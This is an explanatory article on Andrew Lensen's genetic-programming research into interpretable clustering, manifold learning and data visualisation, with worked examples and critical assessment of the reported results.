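# Andrew Lensen's research on interpretable machine learning through genetic programming

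## Genetic programming and its use in clustering

Andrew Lensen is a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand. His research uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution, to produce human-readable formulas that group, compress or plot data. His staff profile, Victoria University of Wellington's *Andrew Lensen*, shows that he holds three degrees from the university, became a lecturer there in 2020 and has directed its AI programme since October 2024. He is also a director of LensenMcGavin AI, a consultancy on responsible AI that he helped to launch in 2025, and in 2026 he received the Critic and Conscience of Society award. His doctorate dates from 2019. The thesis, which went online later as Lensen (2021), *Evolutionary Feature Manipulation in Unsupervised Learning*, dealt with unsupervised learning, the branch of machine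 learning that looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Mengjie Zhang and Bing Xue supervised it and went on to write many papers with him. Nearly all of his work is joint. Langdon, in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Andrew Lensen*, lists 24 papers besides the thesis, of which Lensen is first author of 14 and sole author of one, while colleagues and students led the rest.

### How genetic programming works

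Genetic programming searches for a formula that does a given job well. It represents each formula as a tree. The leaves are constants and input features, which are measured properties of each item in a dataset, such as pixel values or clinical signs. Operations such as addition or taking the larger of two values sit where branches meet, and the root produces the result.

The search begins with random trees. *Towards Better Explainable AI Through Genetic Programming* (Mei, 2021), a conference tutorial by a colleague of Lensen's, describes the usual way to build them. The algorithm starts at the root and picks a building block at random. If the block is an operation, the algorithm picks another block for each of its inputs; if it is a feature or a constant, that branch ends. Repeating this a few hundred times or more gives a starting population in which nearly all the trees are useless.

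The tutorial includes a small table of data that is convenient for following the rest by hand. When x is 1, 2 and 3, y is 0.8, 3.8 and 8.8, and the task is to find a formula that gives y from x. The fitness function, the score by which genetic programming judges a candidate, can here be the mean squared error, so lower is better. Suppose that the random population happens to contain these two trees:

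- x × x, which outputs 1, 4 and 9. It misses by 0.2 each time, for a mean squared error of 0.04.
- (x + x) − 0.2, which outputs 1.8, 3.8 and 5.8. It is exactly right in the middle but misses by 1 and by 3 at the ends, for an error of 3.33.

The next step is selection, often by tournament, which draws a few trees at random and makes the best one a parent. A mediocre tree can still win if the others drawn are worse, so (x + x) − 0.2 has some chance of becoming a parent alongside x × x. Crossover then swaps a branch from one parent with a branch from the other. If x × x replaces (x + x) in the first tree, the child is (x × x) − 0.2, which outputs 0.8, 3.8 and 8.8 and has no error. The other child, x + x, has an error of 3.11 and probably won't become a parent.

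Mutation replaces a random branch with a new, randomly generated one. Turning the 0.2 in the perfect child into another x would give x × x − x and raise the error to 3.91. Most mutations increase the error, but they bring in material that the starting population may have lacked. To preserve good solutions, many versions also copy the best few trees unchanged into the next generation. The cycle then repeats, typically for a fixed number of generations. In this example, the search found both the shape of the formula, a square minus a small constant, and the value of the constant without being given either. This is the method's main attraction for anyone who wants to learn something from the answer.

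However, nothing in that procedure keeps a formula short. If accuracy is the only goal, trees tend to grow, so researchers often add small size as a second goal. With two goals, there is usually no single best tree. One tree dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one of them. The trees that no other tree dominates form the Pareto front, where a more accurate tree is always a larger one. A user can then choose a tree from the front by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

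Mei gives an example from work with Shaolin Wang's method of evolving rules for routing vehicles, where a lower total cost is better.

On one test problem, a search for low cost alone produced rules that averaged about 75 nodes (leaves and operations in the tree) and a cost of 355. A standard search for both low cost and small size cut the size to 10 nodes but raised the cost to 373, because the population filled up with small, bad rules, which are easy to find and which no other rule beats on size. A modified search that favoured low cost at first and gave size more weight later reached a cost of 358 with about 17 nodes, so most of the bulk in the original rules was unnecessary.

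### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A short formula is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it works by reading it. Linear models and small decision trees are also interpretable. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Mei's tutorial gives an example in which researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an opaque controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree's rule was to go right if the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. This rule is easy to read, but it describes the imitation, and the original controller may behave differently where the imitation is poor. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the model a person reads is the same one that produces the output.

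*Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming*, a 2022 survey by Mei, Chen, Lensen and colleagues, divides the existing research into two groups. In the first, researchers evolve models that are meant to be readable in themselves. In the second, they evolve formulas to explain another, opaque model, or explain an evolved formula with something simpler, such as a linear model.

In their survey, Mei and colleagues claim only that evolved models "tend to be more interpretable" than neural networks and other standard models, because they consist of symbols rather than large arrays of weights. They add that researchers in genetic programming did not explicitly consider interpretability until recently, when explainable AI became popular, and that much of the readability in earlier work was a by-product. They also describe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as complex.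 Whether a person can actually read an evolved model depends on what the search produced. Some studies need a linear model to explain an evolved formula, and hardly anyone could follow a tree with several hundred nodes, even though it consists entirely of symbols.

### Features for k-means

Clustering means grouping similar items without being given the groups in advance. The best-known algorithm is k-means. The user must first choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm then places k centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tends to find round clusters, and it weights every feature equally.

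That last habit is harmful when some features are irrelevant. Lensen, Xue and Zhang give the example of daily weather records that contain both rainfall and the day of the week. Groups based on rainfall may help someone decide when to carry an umbrella, but groups based on the weekday are likely to mislead them.

Lensen's early approach left the k-means algorithm unchanged and altered its input features. In Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2017), *Improving K-means Clustering with Genetic Programming for Feature Construction*, each candidate consists of formulas that combine the original features into new ones. The method is a "wrapper", which means that it judges each candidate by running k-means on the new features and measuring the quality of the resulting clusters. Two ways of laying out the formulas both gave significant improvements on six difficult datasets. A longer paper, Lensen, Xue and Zhang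 (2017), *New representations in genetic programming for feature construction in k-means clustering*, reported similar gains and examined several of the evolved programs to see where the gains came from. In both papers the improvement is over k-means with the original features. This is an easy baseline to beat, since the algorithm's weaknesses on such data motivated the work, and the result does not show how the method would compare with algorithms that lack those weaknesses.

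### Clusters as connected graphs

The next step was to replace k-means and its centres with a graph-based method, which treats items as points and draws a line between any two that are similar enough. Points connected by lines, directly or through other points, form a cluster, which can be long, curved or hollow. The choice of lines determines both the clusters and how many there are, so the number does not have to be set in advance.

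In *GPGC*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2017) used genetic programming for this and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. They reported that it performed well on all their datasets, but that it significantly outperformed every existing method they tried only on the hardest ones, whose clusters were ellipsoidal.

*Genetic Programming for Evolving Similarity Functions for Clustering* (Lensen, Xue and Zhang, 2019), printed in the journal *Evolutionary Computation* in 2020, later gave a much fuller account. Each tree is a similarity function that takes two items and returns one number. With m features per item, the tree can use 2m inputs, plus random constants. The operations are the four of ordinary arithmetic, the absolute values of a sum and a difference, maximum, minimum, and an "if" that returns one of two values depending on whether a third is positive. Maximum, minimum and "if" let a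 formula behave differently in different parts of the data.

One of the paper's example similarity functions adds the two items' values for feature 1 and takes the absolute difference between the second item's feature 5 and the first item's feature 2. It then subtracts the first item's feature 3 from the larger of these two results. If the feature 1 values are 0.2 and 0.3, their sum is 0.5. If the second item's feature 5 is 0.2 and the first item's feature 2 is 0.9, the difference is 0.7. The larger result is 0.7, so if the first item's feature 3 is 0.1, the similarity is 0.6. Swapping the two items could give a different number because the representation doesn't require the function to be symmetrical.

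To build clusters, the algorithm computes each item's similarity to a shortlist of neighbours and draws one line from the item to the neighbour with the highest score. The shortlist contains the nearest items by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Its length is the cube root of the number of items, rounded up, which is 15 for a dataset of 2,903 items. The algorithm uses a shortlist because comparing every item with every other, for each tree in each generation, would take far too long.

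The fitness function needs no correct answers. It combines these measurements of the clusters:

- Sparsity: for each item in a cluster, find the distance to its nearest fellow member, then take the largest of these distances. A low value means that no member is isolated.
- Separation: the shortest distance from any member of the cluster to any item outside it.
- Connectedness: for each item, look at its 10 nearest neighbours and add up 1 ÷ distance for those in the same cluster, counting no neighbour for more than 10. Average this within each cluster, then across clusters.

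Fitness is connectedness divided by the mean ratio of sparsity to separation, and higher is better. None of these measures uses a cluster's centre, so a long thin cluster without gaps can score as well as a round one. They all use Euclidean distance over the full set of features, so the distance that the evolved function is meant to replace still determines which neighbours are eligible and how the final clusters score.

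Lensen and colleagues also tried giving each candidate several trees and adding up their outputs, so that different trees could specialise. They settled on seven trees and applied crossover to every matching pair of trees at once. This version agreed with the true clusters significantly better than a single tree did on six datasets. The search ran for 100 generations with a population of 1,024.

### How the evolved functions performed

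The tests used 17 artificial datasets, three with roughly round clusters and 14 with elliptical ones. They had between 10 and 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 clusters. Lensen and colleagues avoided real datasets because these are usually labelled by class, and a class need not form a cluster. In the Iris data, for example, two of the three flower species overlap so much that a sensible algorithm often finds two groups. In artificial data, the true clusters are known. The team hoped to test real data too but could not find suitable labels, so the experiments provide no evidence about it.

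The comparison used six baselines. k-means++, an improved k-means, was given the true number of clusters. OPTICS, which looks for dense regions, ran with nine settings, and the comparison used the result closest to the true clusters. Markov clustering (MCL) simulates random walks on a graph. MOCK evolves clusters directly and balances several goals. The other two were deliberately naive graphs that join each item to its two or three nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true clusters and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

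The seven-tree method had the highest average score on six of the 17 datasets. MOCK and the three-neighbour graph won four each, MCL two, the two-neighbour graph one, and k-means++ and OPTICS none. A sample of the scores shows how uneven the picture is:

| Clusters | Features | True number | Seven evolved trees | MOCK | Three-neighbour graph | k-means++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 10 | 40 | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.895 |
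| Elliptical | 10 | 10 | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.323 | 0.552 |
| Elliptical | 10 | 40 | 0.522 | 0.232 | 0.082 | 0.417 |
| Elliptical | 50 | 10 | 0.987 | 0.811 | 0.999 | 0.485 |
| Elliptical | 100 | 40 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.711 | 0.268 |
| Elliptical | 1,000 | 20 | 0.810 | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.376 |

The evolved functions did not score highest on any of the three datasets with round clusters. MCL scored highest on two of them, with nearly perfect scores of 0.998 and 0.999, and MOCK scored highest on the third. The evolved functions had their clearest successes on the elliptical data, where MCL mostly did badly. With 1,000 features and 100 clusters, they scored 0.916, compared with 0.434 for MOCK and 0.103 for k-means++.

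The authors argue mainly from consistency. Across the datasets with 100 or more features, the evolved functions never averaged below 0.771, while MOCK ranged from 0.434 to 0.897. This seems a fair argument against MOCK, but a weaker one against the three-neighbour graph, which involves no search and still won four times, always on data with at least 50 features. However, that graph performed very poorly on the elliptical data with 10 features, and a user cannot know beforehand whether two neighbours or three is the right number.

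Higher fitness did not always mean better clusters. On the round dataset with 40 clusters, using seven trees instead of one raised fitness from 57.8 to 60.4 but lowered agreement with the true clusters from 0.958 to 0.943. The drop is small, but it shows that the search was optimising a proxy for cluster quality.

### Reading one of the functions

For a dataset with 1,000 features and 20 clusters, Lensen and colleagues printed one evolved candidate in full, after working out constants and deleting branches that had no effect. Put into words, the similarity of an item and a possible neighbour is the sum of:

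- the neighbour's value for feature 312
- a weighted sum of two features
- a non-linear mixture of five features
- feature 458, cut off at a threshold so that it matters little
- the largest of a feature, a fixed number and the difference between two features
- the absolute difference between two features, one of them rescaled
- the larger of two features, with a minus sign in front

The full similarity measure uses 15 of the 1,000 features. The neighbour it ranks nearest to an item is also the nearest by Euclidean distance only 2.67% of the time, and on average is roughly the sixth nearest by that distance. The clusters were still distinct when the team plotted the data using only those 15 features, so the search had evidently kept features that matter.

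This is far easier to inspect than a distance over 1,000 features, but it is less clear how much a reader understands after inspecting it. The first term favours any neighbour with a high value for feature 312, without comparing the two items. Because the data are artificial, feature 312 has no meaning that an expert could recognise. Lensen and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say why the trees work well for each item, and instead describe each tree's general behaviour. They base their argument for interpretability on the small number of features and the visible structure of the trees, and did not test it on readers. The candidate also scored higher than is typical for the method, with 0.96 against an average of 0.81 on that dataset over 30 runs.

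### Simpler features and other algorithms

Two later papers, both with students as first authors, addressed issues left open by the earlier work. In one of them, *Evolving Simpler Constructed Features for Clustering Problems with Genetic Programming*, Schofield and Lensen (2020) built features for k-means++ using parsimony pressure, which steers the search towards smaller trees, for example by adding a size penalty to the score. The features were significantly simpler, and k-means++ performed no better or worse with them. This suggests that the earlier formulas contained redundant parts that made them unnecessarily hard to read.

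The similarity functions had also evolved for one particular way of drawing graphs, and Lensen and colleagues had expected that a different clustering algorithm would need functions optimised for it. *Genetic Programming for Evolving Similarity Functions Tailored to Clustering Algorithms* (Andersen, Lensen and Xue, 2021) presents a framework that takes a dataset and a clustering algorithm and evolves a measure of dissimilarity to suit both. The resulting clusters scored highly on measures of cluster quality, but such scores deserve some caution because, in the earlier experiments, fitness could rise while agreement with the true clusters fell.

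## Evolving formulas that reduce many features to a few

In 2019 Lensen, Xue and Zhang moved from clustering to manifold learning, which uses non-linear methods to find a few new dimensions that preserve the structure of data with many features. It relies on the observation that most datasets have far more features than they need. For example, the COIL20 dataset contains 1,440 photographs, each with 1,024 pixels, of 20 objects on a turntable. Pictures of the same object differ mainly in angle, so in principle one number could replace most of what the pixels record about its position.

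Embedding methods output only each item's new position, while mapping methods output a function that computes that position from the item's original features. A mapping can place new items without rerunning the method, and if the function is simple enough, a person can read it to understand what the new dimensions mean. However, a mapping is harder to find because one function has to place every item well, while an embedding method can move each point freely.

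Lensen's papers compare the evolved mappings mainly with these methods:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) makes each new dimension a weighted sum of all the features, with weights that capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. It is a mapping method, but a linear one.
- t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that items are neighbours, then arranges points, usually in two or three dimensions, so that the probabilities match. It is an embedding method.
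- UMAP, a successor to t-SNE, links neighbouring items in a network of stronger and weaker connections and looks for a low-dimensional layout with a similar network. Lensen's papers class it as an embedding method too.

Two older embedding methods, multidimensional scaling (MDS) and locally linear embedding (LLE), also appear. MDS preserves the distances between items. LLE describes each item as a weighted mix of its neighbours and preserves those weights.

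### GP-MaL: one tree for each new dimension

In *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2019) introduced GP-MaL. To their knowledge, it was the first use of genetic programming to directly learn a mapping from many features to a few. Langdon lists the paper as a best paper at that year's European genetic programming conference.

Each candidate has one tree per output dimension. For a two-dimensional plot, one tree computes an item's horizontal position and the other its vertical. The leaves are scaled features and random constants between −1 and 1. The operations include addition, multiplication, maximum, minimum and "if", plus a sum of five inputs that encourages the use of many features. Two more operations come from neural networks: ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, and the sigmoid, which maps any number to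 a value between 0 and 1.

The fitness function rewards trees that keep each item's neighbours in the same order. It ignores the distances themselves, which become hard to tell apart when there are many features. For each item, the algorithm ranks the other items from nearest to farthest, once by the original features and once by the trees' outputs. A neighbour scores 1 if it keeps its place and less the further it moves, based on a bell curve. If the curve's setting of 20 is its standard deviation, a neighbour scores 0.96 for moving one place, 0.32 for moving 20 and 0.05 for moving 40. Fitness is the average score over all items and neighbours.

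Suppose an item has neighbours 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and the trees reorder them as 2, 3, 1. Neighbour 1 has moved two places and the others one each, so they score 0.92, 0.96 and 0.96. The average is 0.95, which is nearly perfect, even though the nearest of the three neighbours is now the farthest. A shift of two places is trivial among 2,000 items, but someone has to choose the setting that determines how harshly the score penalises shifts.

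Ranking all of each item's neighbours for every candidate would be slow, so GP-MaL uses a sample. It takes the 10 nearest neighbours, then 10 of the next 20, 10 of the next 40, and so on. For 2,000 items, this comes to about 77 neighbours per item instead of 1,999, sampled most densely near the item.

### How GP-MaL compared with existing methods

Manifold learning is difficult to score fairly because any direct measure of preserved structure favours methods that optimise something similar. GP-MaL, for example, would do well on its own fitness function. Lensen and colleagues instead used labelled datasets and hid the labels during manifold learning. They then tested how accurately a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, could predict the labels from the new dimensions. If an algorithm has failed to preserve the data's structure, the classes should be harder to tell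 apart.

They ran each method 40 times on each of ten datasets, which had between 13 and 1,024 features. The table gives the number of datasets on which GP-MaL was significantly better, then the number on which it was significantly worse. The last column uses the cube root of the number of features, which is about 10 for 1,024 features.

| Compared with | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | Cube root |
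|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 8–1 | 6–3 | 4–5 | 6–4 |
| MDS | 6–3 | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–3 |
| LLE | 4–5 | 7–3 | 7–3 | 7–2 |
| t-SNE | 2–8 | 4–6 | 6–4 | 6–4 |

In two dimensions, GP-MaL won 2 comparisons with t-SNE and lost 8, but in five it won 6 and lost 4. Some of the two-dimensional losses were large, with GP-MaL scoring 0.628 to t-SNE's 0.948 on COIL20 and 0.639 to 0.935 on a dataset of handwritten digits. The five-dimensional wins are less impressive because t-SNE is designed for plots in two or three dimensions. On the Ionosphere dataset, t-SNE's accuracy fell from 0.890 in two dimensions to 0.714 in five.

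Scaling may also have helped GP-MaL. On the Wine dataset, it scored 0.955 in two dimensions, compared with 0.764 for PCA and 0.718 for t-SNE. The paper mentions scaling the features only for the evolved trees. If the other methods received raw values, features with the largest ranges would have dominated their distances. In the follow-up a year later, PCA did about as well on Wine as the evolved mappings. I would put little weight on the Wine result, although this doesn't prove scaling was the cause.

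The evolved trees varied a lot in size, and the fitness function did not favour small ones. In one pair for the handwritten digits, one tree simply added two features, while the other contained 73. A model for Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, had four small trees and a larger one. One of the small trees returned feature 475 either unchanged or passed through a sigmoid, depending on feature 138.

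### What accuracy leaves out

In *On genetic programming representations and fitness functions for interpretable dimensionality reduction*, an independent comparison from the Netherlands, Uriot, Alderliesten and colleagues (2022) point out three drawbacks of using accuracy as a proxy: it assumes that the classes are an important part of the data's structure, it ignores interesting structure that the labels don't capture, and it can't be used on unlabelled data, where people may most need manifold learning. They also measured how well a neural network could reconstruct the original features from the new dimensions. Methods with high accuracy often did worse at this.

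Lensen's comparisons also don't show how well an evolved mapping works on items the search never saw, even though reuse is one of the main arguments for having a mapping. Embedding methods can't place new items, so to include these methods, the team ran every method on the whole dataset before splitting it to train and test the classifier.

Uriot and colleagues tested whether evolved mappings carry over to new data, comparing several kinds with PCA, LLE and isomap, a method based on distances along the data's surface, on five datasets. Some of their mappings used a fitness function similar to GP-MaL's, which rewards preserving the order of neighbours. In two dimensions, LLE and isomap generally did best. On a dataset of sign-language movements, isomap scored 0.46, the order-preserving mappings 0.34 and PCA 0.28. The gaps were mostly smaller in three dimensions. These experiments did not run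 GP-MaL itself, but they suggest that evolved mappings can carry over to new data and that their weakness in two dimensions is real.

The formulas were also very short, because the researchers limited the trees' depth and allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For one image dataset, a mapping used feature 18 unchanged as one dimension and x14 − x17(x5 + x9) − x18 + x2 as the other. Adding cosines and logarithms made the results significantly worse.

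### GP-MaL-MO: letting the search vary the number of dimensions

Users of GP-MaL have to choose the number of dimensions in advance, which is awkward when exploring unfamiliar data. Lensen, Zhang and Xue (2020), in *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning*, removed this requirement with GP-MaL-MO. Candidates start with different numbers of trees, and a new mutation adds or removes a tree. The search has two goals, to preserve the order of neighbours and to use few trees, so a single run produces a Pareto front of mappings with different numbers of dimensions. Crossover only combines trees in the same position, which makes the first trees more likely to capture broad structure and later ones more likely to add detail.

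The new method also replaced the bell curve with Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for a complete reversal, and there is nothing to tune. If n is the number of neighbours and d is how many places each one has moved, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

cost = (1 − correlation) ÷ 2

In the earlier example, neighbours 1, 2, 3 become 2, 3, 1. They move 2, 1 and 1 places, and the squares of these moves sum to 6. The correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 24 = −0.5, which gives an error of 0.75. A perfect ordering has an error of 0 and a random one averages 0.5, so this mapping did worse than chance for that item. The bell curve gave the same reordering 0.95 out of 1 because it counted places moved regardless of the list's length. A candidate's overall error is the average over all items.

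On most of the 11 test datasets, cost fell and accuracy rose quickly as the search added trees, then both levelled off, with little improvement beyond about 30 to 45 trees. The exception was Madelon, where only five of the 500 features carry independent information about the classes and most of the rest are noise. Accuracy on Madelon peaked at around five trees, which used the useful features or copies of them, and then dropped while the cost kept falling. The extra trees were probably preserving the structure of the noise, which is reasonable for an algorithm without labels but made the result less useful here.

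Lensen and colleagues compared GP-MaL-MO with PCA, MDS, LLE, UMAP and a simple autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. For each dataset, they combined each method's accuracy over 1 to 20 dimensions into one score, once using a random forest and once using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by looking at the items closest to it. The only statistically significant difference was that UMAP beat GP-MaL-MO with the nearest-neighbour classifier. They concluded that GP-MaL-MO is "competitive with all existing MaL [manifold learning] methods".

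The tests don't show that the methods are equally good. A non-significant result means only that the difference could be due to chance, which is hard to rule out with 11 datasets. With the random forest, UMAP scored higher on nine of the 11, but the difference was not significant. A fair coin tossed 11 times would give a split at least that lopsided about one time in 15. The team rightly corrected for several comparisons, which makes a real difference even harder to detect. To argue for equality, they would have needed to define the smallest gap that would matter and show that the true gap is probably smaller.

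Averaging over up to 20 dimensions also hides GP-MaL-MO's weak performance with few dimensions, which Lensen and colleagues call its major limitation. On the handwritten digits, UMAP reached nearly 98% accuracy with one dimension, while GP-MaL-MO needed about ten to get close.

Results could be very good with more dimensions. One model for COIL20 has 29 trees and uses 47 of the 1,024 features, which are pixels. A random forest using the model's output identifies the object in 99.1% of test images. Twenty-three of the trees each select one pixel, and the other six combine pixels and bring in 24 more. Most of the model is therefore trivial to read, but the search mainly did feature selection, choosing some original features and discarding the rest. The comparison included no feature selection method, so it is unclear how much the six formulas that combine pixels contributed. The model is also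 a hand-picked example. Cravens, Lensen and colleagues, who later worked on simplifying the trees, wrote in *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning* (2024) that the earlier ones "often became complex".

### Putting the nearest neighbours first

Spearman's correlation weights all parts of the list equally. Reordering 1, 2, 3 as 3, 1, 2 moves the farthest neighbour to the front and gives a penalty of 0.75, the same as moving the nearest to the back. The sampling gives close neighbours some extra weight, but the fitness functions still favoured the overall layout of the data. This is a problem for classification, which usually depends most on whether an item stays among its nearest neighbours.

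Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2021), in *Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning*, a journal paper printed in 2022, therefore ignored everything except each item's 30 nearest neighbours. The new cost has two parts:

- Each of the 30 that is missing from the item's new neighbourhood adds a penalty. The penalty is nearly 1 for the nearest neighbour, 0.5 for the 15th and 0 for the 30th.
- Those that remain add a penalty for being out of order, averaged so that the total cannot exceed 1.

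Before the team added the weights for nearness, losing a neighbour always carried a larger penalty than any amount of misordering. The weights relax that rule for neighbours near the end of the list, where a loss matters less. The algorithm finds the new neighbours approximately to keep the search fast.

The tests covered 12 datasets, with up to 15,153 features, and used between one and ten trees. The new method was significantly more accurate than GP-MaL across the datasets at every number of trees. With one tree on Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters, it was nearly twice as accurate. Both methods used a population of 100, whereas the original GP-MaL experiments used 1,024, so GP-MaL may have performed worse in these tests than it could have.

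The trees were also smaller than GP-MaL's, although the new fitness function did not reward small size. They contained fewer than 40% as many features and 40% to 50% as many operations. In one seven-tree model for the handwritten digits, five trees each select a single feature, and the whole model uses 19 features. It reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for PCA, which uses 649 weights for each of its seven dimensions.

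UMAP still performed better on data with very many features. Lensen and colleagues suggest that an embedding method is less affected by a large number of features because it doesn't have to search possible combinations of them for a formula. Among methods other than GP-MaL, the new method significantly outperformed only PCA and MDS, and only in one or two dimensions.

### Learning from UMAP and autoencoders

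If UMAP finds better layouts, researchers could use genetic programming to find formulas for them. Schofield and Lensen (2021), in *Using Genetic Programming to Find Functional Mappings for UMAP Embeddings*, tried two ways to do this. In one, UMAP runs first, and genetic programming then evolves trees to reproduce its positions. In the other, genetic programming uses UMAP's cost function as the fitness function, so the trees can produce a different layout that is good by the same standard. Schofield and Lensen reported promising performance compared with UMAP.

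If the user keeps UMAP's plot, a formula that copies UMAP's positions is a post hoc explanation, like the decision tree that imitated a pole-balancing controller. The user can avoid relying on a post hoc explanation by plotting the formula's own output, though that plot may be worse than UMAP's.

Another method uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the features into a few numbers and a decoder approximates the original features from them. In *A Genetic Programming Encoder for Increasing Autoencoder Interpretability*, Schofield, Slyfield and Lensen (2023) replaced the encoder with evolved trees and kept a neural network as the decoder. The decoder can be opaque because understanding the new dimensions requires reading only the encoder.

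This also avoids a problem Uriot and colleagues met when they evolved both the encoder and the decoder. Their decoder needed one tree for each original feature, which would mean 1,024 trees for COIL20. Schofield and colleagues found their hybrid competitive with ordinary autoencoders and with an evolved mapping that had no decoder.

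## Making the evolved formulas simple enough to read

A person can learn from an evolved tree only if it is small enough to read, and the methods described so far did not reliably produce small trees. Lensen and his colleagues therefore made simplicity a goal of the search, which meant choosing how to measure it. They later also tried explaining the formulas in words.

### GP-tSNE: a plot from two formulas

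*Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (Lensen, Xue and Zhang, 2020) introduced GP-tSNE, which makes two-dimensional plots. As in GP-MaL, each candidate has one tree per axis. The search optimises for both accurate plots and small trees, so one run produces a Pareto front that ranges from crude plots with tiny formulas to accurate plots with huge formulas.

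The accuracy score is t-SNE's own cost function, where p is the probability that two items are neighbours according to their original features, and q is the probability according to their positions in the plot:

cost = sum over all pairs of p × ln(p ÷ q)

A pair with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 adds 0.14 to the cost, while a pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 subtracts 0.07. The cost therefore mainly penalises plots that place true neighbours far apart. The total cost has a minimum of 0, when p and q match for every pair.

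The other score is the number of nodes in the two trees, not counting zeros that serve only as placeholders. A sigmoid counts the same as an addition. The leaves can be constants, features or neighbourhood averages. A neighbourhood average is the mean of a feature over an item's three nearest neighbours. It is less noisy than a single value and helps keep similar items together.

GP-tSNE is much slower than t-SNE. It runs 100 candidates for 2,500 generations, which requires up to 250,000 evaluations of the cost function, compared with 1,000 for t-SNE. On a dataset of 2,310 image segments, GP-tSNE took 30 hours and t-SNE took about two minutes, although GP-tSNE produced a series of plots in its run.

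Lensen and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets, judging the plots mainly by eye, as is usual in visualisation research. They found GP-tSNE's plots consistently better than GP-MaL's. As datasets grew, t-SNE's plots became clearer than GP-tSNE's, and t-SNE was clearly the best on COIL20, the photographs of objects on a turntable.

### Reading a plot of skin conditions

The team examined one dataset closely. It describes 358 cases of six skin conditions using 34 features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The simplest model that gave a reasonable plot has 13 nodes, ten in the first tree and three in the second:

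x = f5 + f11 + f32 + 2 × nf14 − f21 − nf21

y = nf20 − f15

Here f21 is a patient's own value for feature 21, and nf21 is the average for the three most similar patients. The formulas use seven features, yet two vertical lines through the plot roughly separate the conditions into three groups, with psoriasis on the left, lichen planus and one other condition on the right, and the rest in between.

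Feature 21 is thinning of the suprapapillary epidermis, part of the outer layer of the skin. It is the only feature that the first formula subtracts. If a patient and the three most similar patients all have a value of 1, x is 2 lower than if they all had 0. A standard textbook on skin pathology associates this thinning with psoriasis, so patients with psoriasis should appear on the left.

This is a good example of what a formula can add to a plot. t-SNE would also show a separate group of patients, but not which features distinguish them. The researchers also say that a clinician could use the analysis to see that feature 21 alone would diagnose psoriasis with reasonable accuracy. They did not test this, and the formula for x contains four other features. They also knew the diagnoses when they interpreted the plot, and the link to psoriasis was already in the textbook. It is encouraging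 that someone can recover a known fact from the formula, but this isn't a new medical finding.

The formulas are also less self-contained than they look. The complexity score counts nf14 as a single node, but calculating it for a new patient means finding the three most similar patients in the dataset, which requires all 34 features and the stored records.

Lensen and colleagues then examined larger models on the front. In the 19-node model, the first formula puts most of its weight on feature 32 and clearly separates lichen planus. The models they examined with up to 33 nodes only add and subtract. Non-linear operations first appear at 59 nodes, by which point adding nodes improves the result only slightly. Going from 33 to 59 nodes lowers the cost by about 0.1, and so does going from 59 to 104. The most readable models are therefore short sums. PCA also produces sums, but it gives a weight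 to every feature, so GP-tSNE's are easier to read. A linear method restricted to a few features might share this advantage, but the experiments compared GP-tSNE only with t-SNE and GP-MaL.

Lensen and his co-authors did not try to analyse models with more than 100 nodes in detail. They say that such trees become difficult to interpret and eventually "as much of a black box as t-SNE itself". The larger trees are still useful for placing new items.

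### GP-EMaL: a more detailed measure of complexity

By node count, x1 + x2 and max(x1, x2) are equally hard to read. Cravens and colleagues designed a more detailed measure for GP-EMaL, a version of GP-MaL-MO that is still designed to preserve the order of neighbours but minimises complexity instead of the number of trees.

The measure gives each operation a cost that depends on the complexity of the branches below it, L and R. These are the default rules:

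| Operation | Cost | Cost if L = 2 and R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction | L + R | 5 |
| Multiplication, division | the largest of L × R, L and R | 6 |
| Maximum, minimum, absolute value, ReLU, sigmoid | 2 to the power of (L + R) | 32 |

The exponential penalty is very large for applying a sigmoid to a large branch but fairly small for applying one to a single feature. This pushes the hardest operations down towards the leaves. Users can change the penalties to suit their field. For example, a physicist who works with waves might give sines a low penalty.

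If a single feature has a complexity of 1, the rule for multiplication gives the product of two features a complexity of only 1, compared with 2 for their sum, although Cravens and colleagues intended multiplication to count as more complex than addition.

There are two additional penalties. The first discourages lopsided trees. If the branches on either side of an operation differ in size by d nodes, the penalty is 2^d - 1. The stated reason is that a lopsided tree is harder to follow because it has more layers of nested functions than a balanced tree of the same size. This seems reasonable for a chain of different functions, but less so for a simple sum. Most readers would drop the brackets and see no difference between (x1 + x2) + (x3 + x4) and ((x1 + x2) + x3) + x4, but the first has no penalty, while the second has a penalty of 15 at the root and 3 one level down, or 18 in total.

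The second penalty applies to trees larger than 75% of the maximum size. The algorithm multiplies such a tree's complexity by twice its size as a fraction of the maximum, so a tree at 80% of the maximum has its complexity multiplied by 1.6. A candidate's total complexity is the sum over all its trees.

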